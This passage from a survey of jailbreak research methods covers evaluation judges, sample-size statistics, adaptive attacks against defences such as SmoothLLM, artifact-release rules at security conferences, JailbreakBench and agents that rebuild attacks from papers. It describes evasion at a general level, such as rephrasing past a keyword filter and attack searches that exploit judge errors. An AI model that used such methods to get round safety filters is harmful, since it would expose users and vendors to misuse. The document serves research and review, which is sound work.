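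*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges with human labels on two datasets. JADES agreed best with the labels on all five measures on both datasets, and StrongREJECT also did consistently well. The judge from the HarmBench benchmark, a classifier trained for this task, was competitive. The other judges all used the same underlying language model but still differed substantially in how well they agreed with people, so the differences must come partly from how each method uses the model.

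Reviewers need to see the instructions given to the language model that did the judging, because authors often mention only which model they used. Two teams could use the same model and get different success rates because one asked it "Was this harmful?" and the other gave it a list of criteria.

Newer methods also include *JailMeter* (2026), an evaluation framework presented as evidence-based, and the deliberately conservative judge described in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026). A conservative judge sometimes misses successful jailbreaks, and the paper warns against relying on it alone to certify that a model is safe.

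Reviewers of an attack paper should worry about false successes, because a lenient judge makes an attack look stronger than it is. In a defence paper, they should worry more about real successes that a strict judge missed, since these make the defence look too effective. If a team reports that its defence lowered the success rate to 2%, but the judge misses half of all real successes, the true rate is about 4%.

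The judge causes a further problem when it also guides the attack. A search program that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will find some that produce harmful answers, but it may also find some that exploit the judge's mistakes. *Align to Misalign* partly addresses this by adjusting the scoring instructions to match real outcomes better. Authors can also score the final results with a different judge, preferably with people checking a sample.

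The sample should include answers that the judge counted as failures. If people check only the successes, they will find the false ones but won't know how many real successes the judge missed.

### An invented example of judge choice and sample size

If a team tests an attack with 100 harmful requests, a keyword judge might count 90 successes, while a stricter judge might count 40 in the same 100 answers. The 50-point difference comes entirely from the judges.

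Suppose the team reports the stricter figure, 40%. If the 100 requests are like a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 100, or about 0.049. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, from about 30% to 50%.

A second team then publishes an attack that succeeds on 46 out of 100 requests and claims that it beats the first team's attack. The difference is 6 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 8 points worse to 20 points better, so the two success rates don't show which attack is stronger.

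More requests make the interval narrower, but slowly:

| Number of requests | 95% interval for a measured rate of 40% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 26% to 54% |
| 100 | 30% to 50% |
| 160 | 32% to 48% |
| 313 | 35% to 45% |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% |

JailbreakRadar, by Chu and colleagues, has 160 requests, and StrongREJECT has 313. Even with 313 requests, a difference between attack success rates of 40% and 46% would fall within the margin of error. A team would need more than 1,000 separate requests for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

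Authors can make a stronger comparison by testing both attacks on the same requests and reporting the result for each request. If the second attack succeeds on all 40 requests on which the first succeeded, plus 6 more, a difference that consistent would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But if the second attack succeeds on 16 requests where the first failed and fails on 10 where the first succeeded, the total difference is still 6, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Both cases produce the same success rates, so a reviewer who sees only those rates can't tell which case occurred.

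The calculation also leaves out some uncertainty. Requests in a benchmark may be near duplicates, and 100 requests that include ten versions of the same question provide less information than 100 different ones. Many models give different answers to the same prompt on different days. Adding more requests doesn't correct for a lenient judge. With 10,000 requests, the keyword judge would still report about 90%, but with a very narrow and misleading interval.

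This strengthens Rando's complaint about small improvements. A gain of 5 points on 100 requests is usually within the margin of error, so a paper that relies on one might not even show that its method beats competing ones. A gain of 40 points is well outside that margin, and reviewers have no good reason to demand 1,000 requests before they believe it.

### Comparisons between attacks

Jailbreak papers normally compare a new attack with older ones, but not always fairly. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained in *JailbreakBench* that there was no clear standard for evaluation and that researchers calculated costs and success rates in ways that weren't comparable across papers.

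When comparing attacks by success rate, it is easy to overlook how many prompts each one sends. Suppose one attack gets an answer to 60 of 100 requests by sending up to 20 prompts for each, and another gets 70 by sending up to 2,000. The second has the higher success rate, but the first might also have reached 70 with more prompts. Authors can make the comparison fairer by plotting the success rate against the number of prompts, or by limiting both attacks to the same number per request.

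Chu and colleagues found that researchers had studied attacks in isolation, either on models without safety training or alongside only a few other methods. They collected 17 attacks and tested them all on the same nine safety-trained models, using the same 160 questions from 16 categories of forbidden content. NeurIPS and ACL have accepted comparisons like this, so a team doesn't need a new attack to publish at a machine learning conference.

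The timing of a comparison can also make it unfair. If a vendor has already blocked a specific older attack, a new attack will easily beat it on the current model. This shows that the vendor hasn't blocked the new attack yet, not that the new method is better. The team should also compare the attacks on an open-weight model that hasn't changed, or use saved results from the same version of the commercial model.

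### Defences that face only old attacks

The most serious weakness in a paper on a defence is often that it doesn't test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it. Suppose a bookshop chain adds a filter to its chatbot that blocks any question containing the word "murderer". The filter stops 95 of 100 known jailbreaks, but a customer who knows about it asks about "the guilty character" instead and succeeds 60 times out of 100. The first test measures only how well the defence works against people who don't know about it, and there will be fewer of them after the paper is published.

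Reviewers have missed this kind of weakness at a leading security conference. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) describes Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted for 2024. The Sabre paper's claims seemed impossible to him, and he found that changing one line of code broke the defence. The authors repaired it twice, and each time he broke the new version with another one-line change. Carlini noted that the conference had also accepted a paper with impossible claims the year before.

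The lesson from Sabre also applies to jailbreak defences, although Sabre wasn't one. A failed attack is good evidence for a defence only if the attack was implemented correctly and someone tried hard to make it succeed. If a bug stops the attack, the defence looks excellent. Carlini wrote his post partly to teach readers to catch such mistakes, for example by being suspicious of results that are too good.

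*SmoothLLM* (Robey et al., 2025), published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tested a jailbreak defence more thoroughly. The defence gives the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results to detect an attack. Robey et al. reported that it improved robustness against four attacks, including GCG, and resisted a version of GCG adapted to the defence. They also reported a small but noticeable loss of ordinary performance.

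The adaptive test makes the result more convincing but not conclusive, because the team adapted GCG and a different attacker might adapt something else. No finite number of failed attacks proves that a defence is secure, so a reviewer could keep asking for another adaptive attack forever. A reasonable limit might be to ask for an attack aimed at each part of the defence that the team credits with stopping jailbreaks. For SmoothLLM, that would mean at least one attack that survives small changes to the prompt and one that tries to fool the step that combines the answers.

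The loss of ordinary performance also matters, because a chatbot that refuses every question can't be jailbroken but is useless. If a paper reports only attack success rates, reviewers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from refusing harmless requests.

Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that evaluation is particularly difficult when the attacker can download and alter the model. Through several case studies, they showed that tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. They recommended limiting claims to well-defined threat models. For example, a team might claim that its safeguard resists an attacker who retrains the model for an hour on one computer, without claiming anything about longer retraining. ICLR accepted the paper for 2025, so researchers can also publish there by showing that earlier evaluations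 were too optimistic.

Rando likewise asks researchers to hold defences to a high standard and to learn from earlier work on adversarial examples, in which researchers broke many published defences. He is therefore more critical of weak attack papers than of attacks that expose a weak defence.

### What authors can change in a reply

Some objections are much easier to answer during the review than others. If a reviewer distrusts the judge, a team that saved the models' answers can score them again with a stricter judge in a day or two. Three attacks on six models with 100 requests each produce 1,800 answers, which an automated judge can score overnight. Testing 200 more requests takes longer, but is usually possible if the vendor hasn't closed the team's account. Testing a defence against an adaptive attack could take weeks, and might show that the defence doesn't work well enough to publish.

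Lack of novelty is the hardest objection to answer, because more experiments can't change whether an idea is new. Authors can only explain more clearly how their paper differs from earlier work, or show that the reviewer has misunderstood the difference.

At ICLR in general, reviewers are more likely to raise their scores after a reply that clarifies a point with evidence than after a vague defence, although initial scores strongly predict what happens later. A team that adds a human check to its paper therefore has a better chance of a higher score than one that insists its judge is standard practice.

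The scores for ICLR 2026 aren't a good record of such changes, because the organizers reset them and assigned new area chairs after reviewers' identities leaked. ICLR had received reports of threats, harassment, attempted collusion and pressure on reviewers to change their scores. If an accepted jailbreak paper from that edition has low scores and complaints about its judge, the authors may have answered those complaints well enough to convince the new area chair.

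## Sharing attack prompts and code with reviewers and readers

Suppose a team claims that a particular wording gets a bookshop chain's chatbot to reveal the endings of 60 out of 100 novels. Readers can't check this without the wording, the list and the judge's instructions, but any customer who reads the wording can use it.

Conferences call this material artifacts, meaning the code, data, prompts or models behind a paper's results. Authors can share artifacts in several ways:

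- **Access for reviewers:** the reviewers see the artifacts in confidence while they judge the paper.
- **Release after acceptance:** the authors put the artifacts online for everyone.
- **Controlled access:** the authors or another organization keep the artifacts and give them only to people who ask and qualify.

Sharing attack prompts only with reviewers carries the least risk because few people see them. But it doesn't help later researchers who want to test a new defence against the same attack.

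### Artifact rules at USENIX Security and ACM CCS

USENIX introduced an open science policy in 2025 and tightened it for 2026. Authors had to add an appendix listing every artifact that reviewers needed to evaluate the paper. They also had to post the artifacts at anonymous links by the submission deadline or explain in the appendix why they couldn't. USENIX's example reasons included preventing people from misusing an attack before defences are in place, which suits jailbreaks well.

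Authors may withhold their prompts because an attack still works. If a vendor blocks the attack within weeks, they can then release the prompts. If the attack works on an open-weight model, a defence may never reach every copy, so they could keep giving the same reason indefinitely.

According to USENIX's 2026 call for artifacts, reviewers decided whether a reason for withholding artifacts was good enough. If they decided it wasn't, the authors had to submit the artifacts or have their paper rejected. Authors also had to share whatever wasn't sensitive, so a team that withheld its prompts would still have had to provide the code that calculated its success rates.

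USENIX accepted papers on the condition that everything the authors had supplied at submission stayed publicly available. A separate committee checked that the files were on a site with permanent storage, such as Zenodo. On its own, this condition would have discouraged authors from showing reviewers anything they didn't want to publish. USENIX therefore recommended keeping sensitive files online but requiring people to request access. If authors restricted files that weren't sensitive, USENIX would withdraw its acceptance.

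For 2027, USENIX keeps the appendix and distinguishes more clearly between reviewers and the public. It asks authors to submit their artifacts to reviewers if at all possible, including any they don't plan to publish. Authors can cite "adversarial risk" as a reason not to release an artifact publicly, but USENIX mentions only confidentiality agreements and legal constraints as reasons to withhold one from reviewers. It would therefore normally expect authors to show reviewers even a dangerous jailbreak.

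The 2027 edition also gives authors three days after the paper deadline to anonymize and upload their artifacts. They can't change the paper during this time or the artifacts afterwards.

ACM CCS tried the same three-day grace period in its second 2026 cycle. The chairs desk-reject a paper if its link leads to empty or dubious files after the three days, or if the authors update the files later. If a team discovers while tidying its code that it counted 5 of its 60 successes twice, it can't correct the paper and has to withdraw it.

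ACM CCS requires a similar appendix and accepts the risk of premature release as a reason to withhold an adversarial method. It encourages authors who withhold a method to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts. For example, a team could remove the working prompts but include the model's answers, with dangerous details deleted, so reviewers can check the judge's decisions. Reviewers may reject a paper if an artifact is missing without a convincing reason and they can't evaluate a central claim without it.

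| Conference and edition | Access for reviewers | Public release after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | At submission, unless authors justify an omission | Required for what authors supplied, with restricted storage for sensitive files |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Within three days of the paper deadline, if at all possible | Required for submitted artifacts that can be public |
| ACM CCS 2026, second cycle | Within three days of the paper deadline, unless authors justify an omission | Expected where possible; authors "encouraged" to use a permanent site |

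Both conferences also offer an optional check of whether the artifacts work and reproduce the paper's results. For attacks on commercial models, this check may come too late because the vendor may have changed the model since the paper was submitted. In the first cycle of USENIX Security 2026, authors submitted papers on August 26, 2025, but their discussion with artifact evaluators began more than five months later, on February 6, 2026. If a team also tests its attack on an open-weight model, evaluators can still run the attack on that model.

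### Reproducibility at the machine learning conferences

NeurIPS requires every paper to include a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. NeurIPS desk-rejects papers without one.

The NeurIPS checklist draws on the conference's Code of Ethics, under which authors are expected to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results. This can include code, data or model weights, but no particular one is required. A jailbreak paper that describes its method in detail might therefore comply without releasing its prompts.

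Under the code, authors should also protect models with a high risk of misuse, for example by making users accept a code of conduct before getting access. This principle would cover a model trained to write jailbreaks. It is less clear whether it covers a list of successful prompts, since the passage refers only to models. The prompts may be easier to misuse, because copying them doesn't require a powerful computer.

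ICLR and ACL both adopted the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). ICLR makes submissions public during review, so authors who print working prompts in their paper can't limit them to reviewers. ACL Rolling Review lets authors answer "no" to a checklist question if they explain why.

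NeurIPS is also more welcoming to replications than USENIX Security, which dropped its category for them in 2027. Researchers can publish a reproducibility study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the NeurIPS organizers may then choose it for a special track at the 2026 conference. NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing code for this track but doesn't appear to require it.

### JailbreakBench

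In 2024, Chao and colleagues complained that researchers couldn't reproduce many jailbreak papers. Some authors withheld their prompts or code, and others attacked commercial models that vendors kept changing. Public websites that collected jailbreaks had also gone offline.

The benchmark JailbreakBench includes a public repository of attacks. For each attack, it stores the prompts, the model's answers and the judge's decisions, along with the settings, the success rate and the number of queries. A reader who doubts the judge's decisions can score the saved answers again without running the attack. The first version covered four attacks, and other researchers could submit more.

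The repository also makes it easy to test defences. Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on undefended models and retried them on the same models with a defence added. One attack's success rate on the Vicuna model fell from 69% to 55% with SmoothLLM and to 0% with another defence. But they warned that reused prompts give only a lower bound on the danger, because an attacker could adapt to the defence.

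Saved prompts also go out of date. A popular handwritten prompt worked for 90% of requests to Vicuna but for none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had blocked it.

Chao and colleagues shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies before releasing them. They gave three arguments for making them public:

- **Attackers already have the tools.** The code for most jailbreaks was public. This is a good reason to release prompts from known attacks, but it doesn't apply to a new attack that nobody else has found.
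- **The answers contain little new information.** People could find most of it with a search engine, although this argument is weaker for models that can act.
- **Developers can train models on the prompts.** This could make models more resistant, but the authors could get much of the same benefit by sharing the prompts privately with developers.

The case for releasing the repository was therefore stronger than the case for releasing every future jailbreak. Unlike private sharing, public release lets researchers without contacts at AI companies use the prompts. Within two months, several teams, including Google's Gemini team, were using parts of the benchmark.

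### Jailbreak Foundry

By 2026, withholding code offered less protection because AI systems could often rebuild an attack from the paper. In February, Fang and colleagues presented Jailbreak Foundry, which uses three AI agents to do this. One reads the paper and plans the program, another writes it, and a third compares the code with the plan and flags what needs correcting. The system then runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to the paper's.

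In the July revision of their paper, the team reported rebuilding 30 attacks from 26 papers. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks but had only the paper for the other 8. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

The rebuilt attacks' success rates typically differed from the originals by 5.7 percentage points. On average they were only 0.26 points higher, because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within 5 points of the original result, but six differed by more than 10. The results ranged from 16 points below the original to 20 points above it.

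The procedure also favoured a close match. If an attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and tried to repair the code. The team made no similar correction when an attack exceeded the published rate. This is a sensible way to build a working collection of attacks, but it makes the results weaker evidence that an independent researcher would get the same numbers. The team also used each paper's own definition of success, so a rebuilt attack could match a rate that a lenient judge had inflated.

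The 8 attacks rebuilt from text alone were on average about 4.5 points less successful than reported, while the 22 rebuilt with the original code were about 2 points more successful, as calculated from the published rates. The two groups contained different attacks, so the code may not explain the whole gap.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The gain from the code ranged from about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks to nearly 49 for a complicated one. The team chose some of these attacks because their rebuilt versions had outperformed the originals by a wide margin, so the average gain may be smaller for other attacks.

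These results weaken the case for withholding code when the paper already describes a simple attack in full. Anyone with similar AI tools could rebuild the code in under an hour, while reviewers and readers would lose an easy way to find mistakes. Withholding code is more useful when the attack depends on many small details that the paper leaves out, but honest readers would also find those attacks hardest to check.

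The study covered only text attacks that don't use a model's internal values, so it can't show how easily AI agents could rebuild searches that do. Fang and colleagues, whose code is public, acknowledged that their system could make misuse easier and called for responsible release.

### A proposal for three levels of disclosure

In a May 2026 position paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a compromise between publishing everything and trusting authors who publish nothing. They ask NeurIPS to set reproducibility standards for "frontier AI safety claims", meaning claims that concern the safety of highly capable, general-purpose models and could influence governments, technical standards or purchasing decisions.

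They argue that such claims are often the hardest to check, even though they have the most serious consequences. For instance, a company might report that its model refuses 99% of jailbreaks without releasing the jailbreaks or the scoring rules.

Authors would list each safety claim in a claim inventory. For each one, they would state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, what evidence a reader would need, and how uncertain the result is. They would also choose a level of disclosure:

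| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model versions | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Full evidence to a panel or approved auditors; a summary to the public | Strong conclusions with qualifications |
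| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

The restricted level is meant to discourage unnecessary secrecy. Authors could still mention a result that no one else had checked, but they couldn't base the paper's main conclusion on it.

NeurIPS would introduce the system over three years. In the first year, it would add five questions to the checklist, and ordinary reviewers would check the claim inventories. In the second year, a confidential panel of five to seven people would examine at most five papers. From the third year on, accepted papers would carry a label showing their level of disclosure, and NeurIPS would penalize authors who broke the rules.

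Authors who justified secrecy poorly would first get a chance to revise their justification. If they refused to accept a different level of secrecy, the meta-review would weaken their claim and the published paper would carry a "Restricted Claim" label. If they had asked for confidential review in bad faith, the chairs could desk-reject the paper.

### The proposal applied to a live chatbot

Suppose a team finds an attack that gets a commercial chatbot to answer 70 of 100 harmful requests. The team has told the vendor, but the attack still works.

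It is unclear whether the proposal would cover this paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues exclude results that only describe a model's performance, such as "70 of 100". The proposal would probably cover the paper if the team concluded that the vendor's safeguards were inadequate or that the chatbot shouldn't have been released. The model would also have to count as a frontier model, either because of the computing power used to train it or because the paper deals with certain dangerous capabilities. Outsiders often don't know how much computing power a vendor used.

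The proposal is more likely to cover defence papers than attack papers, because defence papers' authors usually want to show that their defence makes a model safe enough. It could therefore demand more evidence from a team that claims to have stopped jailbreaks than from a team that claims to have found a new jailbreak. This is reasonable if people will rely on the defence, but it wouldn't do much to make attack papers reproducible.

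If the attack paper is covered, the controlled level seems best while the attack still works. The team would give the panel its prompts, the saved answers, the judge's instructions, and the dates and versions of its tests. Readers would get a summary and an explanation of what was left out. Once the vendor blocked the attack, the team could publish the prompts with much less risk.

The panel could check whether the judge had counted the 70 successes correctly. But if the vendor had changed the chatbot, the panel couldn't run the attack again, and neither could readers, even after a full release.

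### Cost, trust and unequal access

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that confidential review takes 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper, so full reviews of 50 papers would take 2,000 to 3,000 hours. To reduce the workload, their proposal lets a single expert review less dangerous material, such as a large set of prompts unrelated to weapons or hacking. Most jailbreak papers could probably use this option, but NeurIPS would still have to find the experts.

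Authors also have to trust the people who see their attacks. A reviewer could leak a prompt, use it in a competing paper or pass it to an employer. ACM CCS forbids reviewers to use artifacts for anything except evaluating the paper, and can remove offenders from the committee and ban them from submitting. But the rule is hard to enforce, because ACM CCS also protects reviewers' anonymity by forbidding authors to track who opens their files.

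The proposed panel would work in a secure environment with access logs and no local copies, which would make leaks easier to investigate. Its members would have to withdraw from a case if they had recently worked with the authors or received money from the organization submitting the paper. But when a paper attacks a commercial model, the vendor usually isn't the one submitting it, so NeurIPS would also need to exclude panel members with ties to the vendor, who might want to play down the attack, or to its competitors, who might want to exaggerate it.

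Controlled access can also favour established researchers. A professor with a university email address may get the prompts within a day, while an independent researcher is refused or never gets a reply. If the authors decide who gets access, they can turn away the people most likely to find mistakes. An independent organization could make fairer decisions under published criteria, but it would need money and staff. Authors can reduce the problem by publishing everything that isn't dangerous, including their scoring code and results for each request, so people without access can still check part of the work.

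## Workshops and smaller venues for safety papers

A workshop is a small, usually one-day meeting on a single subject, held alongside a larger conference. It has its own organizers, reviewers and call for papers, so if a NeurIPS workshop accepts a jailbreak paper, the main conference's reviewers may never have seen it.

Workshops have later deadlines than their host conferences. In 2026, the last submission deadline for ACM CCS was April 29, and the conference sent decisions on July 17. AISec, a workshop at the same conference, took submissions until July 24, according to AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026). Teams therefore had a week to revise a rejected jailbreak paper and submit it to the workshop.

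Workshops also decide faster than the main conferences at ICLR and NeurIPS, which take months. SeT LLM (2024), an ICLR workshop on secure and trustworthy language models, scheduled its decisions for 13 days after the submission deadline. The Building Trust in LLMs workshop (2025), also at ICLR, allowed 20 days. The host conference partly sets this pace. For 2026, ICLR suggested a submission deadline of January 30 for workshops and required them to notify authors by March 1.

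Workshop papers can be short. The SeT LLM workshop allowed four pages of main text, and the Building Trust workshop had a track for "tiny papers" of two to four pages. In 2025, ICLR closed its general track for tiny papers and asked each workshop to run one instead. Four pages are enough to describe an attack and print a table of success rates. A human check of the judge's verdicts would probably have to go in an appendix, which reviewers at the Building Trust workshop didn't have to read.

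### Workshops with and without proceedings

A non-archival workshop may put accepted papers online, but it doesn't publish formal proceedings. Authors can usually submit the same paper to a conference afterwards or at the same time. In its 2024 call, SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling, allowed authors to submit papers they were also submitting to NeurIPS 2024 or ICLR 2025. The Safe Generative AI workshop at NeurIPS 2024 allowed papers under review elsewhere, but not papers already accepted elsewhere. Agents in the Wild (2026), which held its second edition at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also welcomed papers recently accepted elsewhere.

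AISec, a workshop at ACM CCS, is archival and publishes its papers through the ACM. Authors can't submit work that substantially overlaps with a paper already published, or under review at a journal or another venue with proceedings. LAMPS, another CCS workshop, had a similar rule in 2025. A team that publishes a jailbreak at AISec will need substantial new material before it can submit a paper on the same attack to CCS itself.

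The better choice depends on how finished the work is. A student who has tested a new attack on two models would probably do better at a non-archival workshop, because the comments could improve a later conference paper. A team with a complete study that it doesn't plan to extend loses little by publishing at AISec.

### IEEE SaTML

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (IEEE SaTML) is small and specialized. The call for its first edition in 2023, which University of Washington ECE (2022) circulated, invited research papers of up to 12 pages, excluding references and appendices, and position papers of at least five pages, as well as systematization of knowledge papers, which ACM CCS doesn't accept.

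IEEE SaTML lists "Novel attacks on machine learning" among its topics, so researchers have less need to argue that a jailbreak paper is in scope than they would at USENIX Security. The 2026 conference took place in Munich from March 23 to 25, and papers were due six months earlier, on September 24, 2025. ICLR's deadline falls at about the same time of year, so many teams probably have to choose between the two.

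### Safety workshops from 2023 to 2026

Several other workshops cover attacks on models. At NeurIPS, these include the Red Teaming GenAI workshop (2024), the Responsible FM workshop (2025) and AdvML-Frontiers' *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), which followed editions in 2022 and 2023. SoLaR also began at NeurIPS, according to the conference's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023).

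The ACL community has at least two relevant workshops with proceedings, TrustNLP and LLMSEC. Ovalle, Chang and colleagues edited the *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP 2024)* (2024). LLMSEC followed in 2025, and *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025) describes it as the first workshop of ACL's special interest group on security, proposed in July 2023. The *Workshop on NLP & LLM Security (LLMSEC)* page in the ACL Anthology lists the number of its papers.

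This table is a partial list of workshops that cover the security, safety or trustworthiness of AI models. The paper counts include all papers in a workshop's programme or proceedings, whether or not they concern jailbreaks. Where only the number of submissions is available, the table gives that instead. A dash marks an unknown value.

| Workshop | Year | Host | Papers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
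| SoLaR | 2023 | NeurIPS | – | – |
| SeT LLM | 2024 | ICLR | – | Non-archival |
| TrustNLP | 2024 | NAACL, the ACL's North American conference | 21 published | Proceedings |
| SoLaR | 2024 | NeurIPS | – | Non-archival |
| AdvML-Frontiers | 2024 | NeurIPS | – | Non-archival |
| Red Teaming GenAI | 2024 | NeurIPS | – | – |
| Safe Generative AI | 2024 | NeurIPS | – | Non-archival |
| Building Trust in LLMs | 2025 | ICLR | – | Non-archival |
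| LLMSEC | 2025 | ACL | 16 published | Proceedings |
| AISec | 2025 | ACM CCS | 24 accepted | Proceedings |
| Responsible FM | 2025 | NeurIPS | – | Non-archival |
| Agents in the Wild | 2026 | ICLR | 235 submitted | – |
| AISec | 2026 | ACM CCS | 39 accepted | Proceedings |

Only AISec has comparable figures for two years, and it grew about 60%, from 24 papers to 39. Some of this growth may come from a wider scope, because the organizers added a category for benchmark papers and a list of AI safety topics, including red-teaming and guardrails for agents. The totals are also a poor measure of jailbreak research. According to AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025), only two of the 24 papers in 2025 had "jailbreak" in their titles, and others dealt with phishing emails and fake audio.

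Workshops also move between conferences. SoLaR moved to the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025 (SoLaR, *Submission Guide*, 2025), and Agents in the Wild moved from ICLR to ICML within a few months. The number of safety workshops at the six conferences could therefore fall even if researchers organize more of them overall.

Growth in workshops on all topics is easier to show. ICLR hosted 20 workshops in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to *Workshops at ICLR 2025* by Sui, Alquier and colleagues. Much of that increase came from scheduling, since ICLR held workshops on two days in 2025 and accepted as many as the rooms allowed. The number stayed at 40 in 2026, although proposals rose from 122 to 151. The organizers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also report steady growth in workshops and attendance, but give no yearly counts. Their 2027 programme includes SAGAI, a workshop on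 secure AI agents.

### What acceptance rates measure

ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135 valid workshop proposals, or 30%. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454, or 22%, for workshops in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta this December. These rates don't measure how hard it is to get a paper into a workshop, since a workshop that passed this selection could still accept nearly every paper it receives.

Few workshops publish acceptance rates for papers. One exception is AI-SS 2026, a small workshop on AI safety and security with no known connection to the six conferences. *Co-Chair (TPC Chair)'s Report* (Li, 2026) records 18 submissions, of which seven were accepted, nine were rejected, and two were withdrawn before review. The acceptance rate is 39% with the withdrawn papers included and 44% without them.

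NeurIPS probably has better data on workshop acceptance rates than it publishes, because it requires organizers proposing a workshop that has run before to state how many papers the workshop received and accepted. If NeurIPS released these figures, readers could at least tell which workshops reject papers.

A non-archival workshop can attract strong papers that are also under review at a conference, so it may have good reason to accept most of them. A high acceptance rate therefore wouldn't prove that the workshop was careless. Readers would need the reviews themselves to judge the reviewing. The Building Trust workshop publishes its reviews of accepted papers, but SeT LLM and Agents in the Wild don't.

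### Ethics, vendors and negative results

Workshops set fewer conditions than most of the main conferences. Three calls show the difference:

| Call | Ethics statement | Notice to vendors | Negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLaR 2024 | Encouraged | No rule | No category, but works in progress are welcome |
| AISec 2026 | Encouraged | No rule | No category, but position papers can criticize earlier research |
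| Agents in the Wild, ICML 2026 | Not requested | No rule | No category, but short papers can report follow-up experiments |

AISec added this encouragement to its call for papers in 2026. Its organizers reject benchmark papers that lack a working link to the benchmark, and they require every author to declare whether they used generative AI.

ACM CCS requires an ethics section in main-conference papers on real-world vulnerabilities. The call for papers for its AISec workshop refers authors to the main conference for formatting but doesn't mention this requirement. A team could therefore submit a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot to AISec without saying whether the vendor knows about it. Reviewers might still object, but they would have no specific rule to cite.

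The short schedule makes this gap more important. Agents in the Wild, a workshop at ICML, accepted submissions until May 1, 2026, planned to send decisions on May 15 and wanted final versions by June 15. A team that submitted on the deadline and notified the vendor the same day would have given it 45 days before the final version was due. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days before publication, so a team following that advice would have had to notify the vendor before submitting or ask the organizers to delay the paper's release.

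A specialized workshop may be a better choice for negative results. ICLR 2025 hosted "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on methods that don't work as well as expected. A team that reran five published jailbreaks and got much lower success rates could have submitted there. Follow-up experiments like this also fit the short papers at Agents in the Wild.

### From a workshop to a main conference

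The StrongREJECT benchmark benefited from both kinds of venue. Souly and colleagues first presented it in a workshop paper, then published it in the Datasets and Benchmarks track at NeurIPS 2024. The central argument changed little between the versions, since the workshop paper already compared judges and reported that jailbreaks can weaken a model. The workshop let other researchers see the problem with lenient judges earlier, and the conference added another round of review and a formal publication.

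One successful case can't show how often this happens. StrongREJECT was also a measurement paper, which can stay useful until a conference decision. A paper on a new attack might no longer be useful by then, because a vendor could have blocked the attack.

Many workshop papers on jailbreaks start from a weaker position than StrongREJECT, but some get noticed. ICLR's 2025 workshop *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* lists *GASP*, which presents an automated method for generating jailbreaks, among the papers chosen for a talk. The workshop was non-archival, so the paper could still be published at a conference.

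Archival workshops are more often a paper's final venue. Both of the 2025 AISec papers with "jailbreak" in their titles address problems that also matter at the main conferences. Cai and colleagues examined how researchers evaluate jailbreaks, and Piet and colleagues studied how to detect them as attacks change over time. In 2026, AISec gave one of its two distinguished paper awards to Sauwens and colleagues for a paper on data leakage in guardrails and automated jailbreak tools. Judging by their titles, none of these papers presents the kind of slightly improved attack that Rando criticized.

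### Faster feedback or weaker review

Workshops give authors faster feedback than the main conferences do. A team can get comments within two to four weeks and use them before the next conference deadline. Supporters can also argue that workshops reduce the load on the main conferences.

Non-archival workshops probably do not reduce the reviewing load on main conferences. If authors send a paper to a workshop and a conference at the same time, two groups of reviewers must read it. Sui and colleagues expected about 3,685 submissions to ICLR's workshops in 2025. At two reviews each, these would require nearly 7,400 reviews on top of the main conference's. Such a workshop saves conference reviewers time only if its comments lead authors to fix or drop a paper before submitting it to a conference. Archival workshops such as AISec reduce the load more directly, because most of their papers won't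 be submitted to a main conference in the same form.

Critics can argue that workshops lend credibility to thin work. SoLaR promised at least two reviewers per paper in 2024, while the ICLR 2026 main conference averaged about four reviews per submission. The organizers of the Red Teaming GenAI workshop asked authors to nominate a potential reviewer to help maintain review quality, which suggests the organizers worried about finding enough qualified people.

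Two reviewers can be enough to catch a lenient judge or an unfair comparison, but they have little time and may see only four pages. This is less of a problem at AISec, where papers can have ten double-column pages and reviewing took almost seven weeks in 2026. Readers should probably trust the success rate reported in a jailbreak paper at a short, non-archival workshop only slightly more than one in a preprint. They may not realize this if the authors list the paper simply as "NeurIPS 2024", which suggests that the main conference accepted it.

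## Whether the rules changed the quality of submissions

Since 2022, security conferences have set up ethics committees, asked for ethics statements, set deadlines for telling vendors about vulnerabilities, and required authors to share their artifacts. These rules take up authors' and reviewers' time, so it matters whether jailbreak submissions have improved. No published study seems to have measured this. The existing evidence covers security papers in general and mostly concerns what authors write about ethics.

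### Five measures of quality

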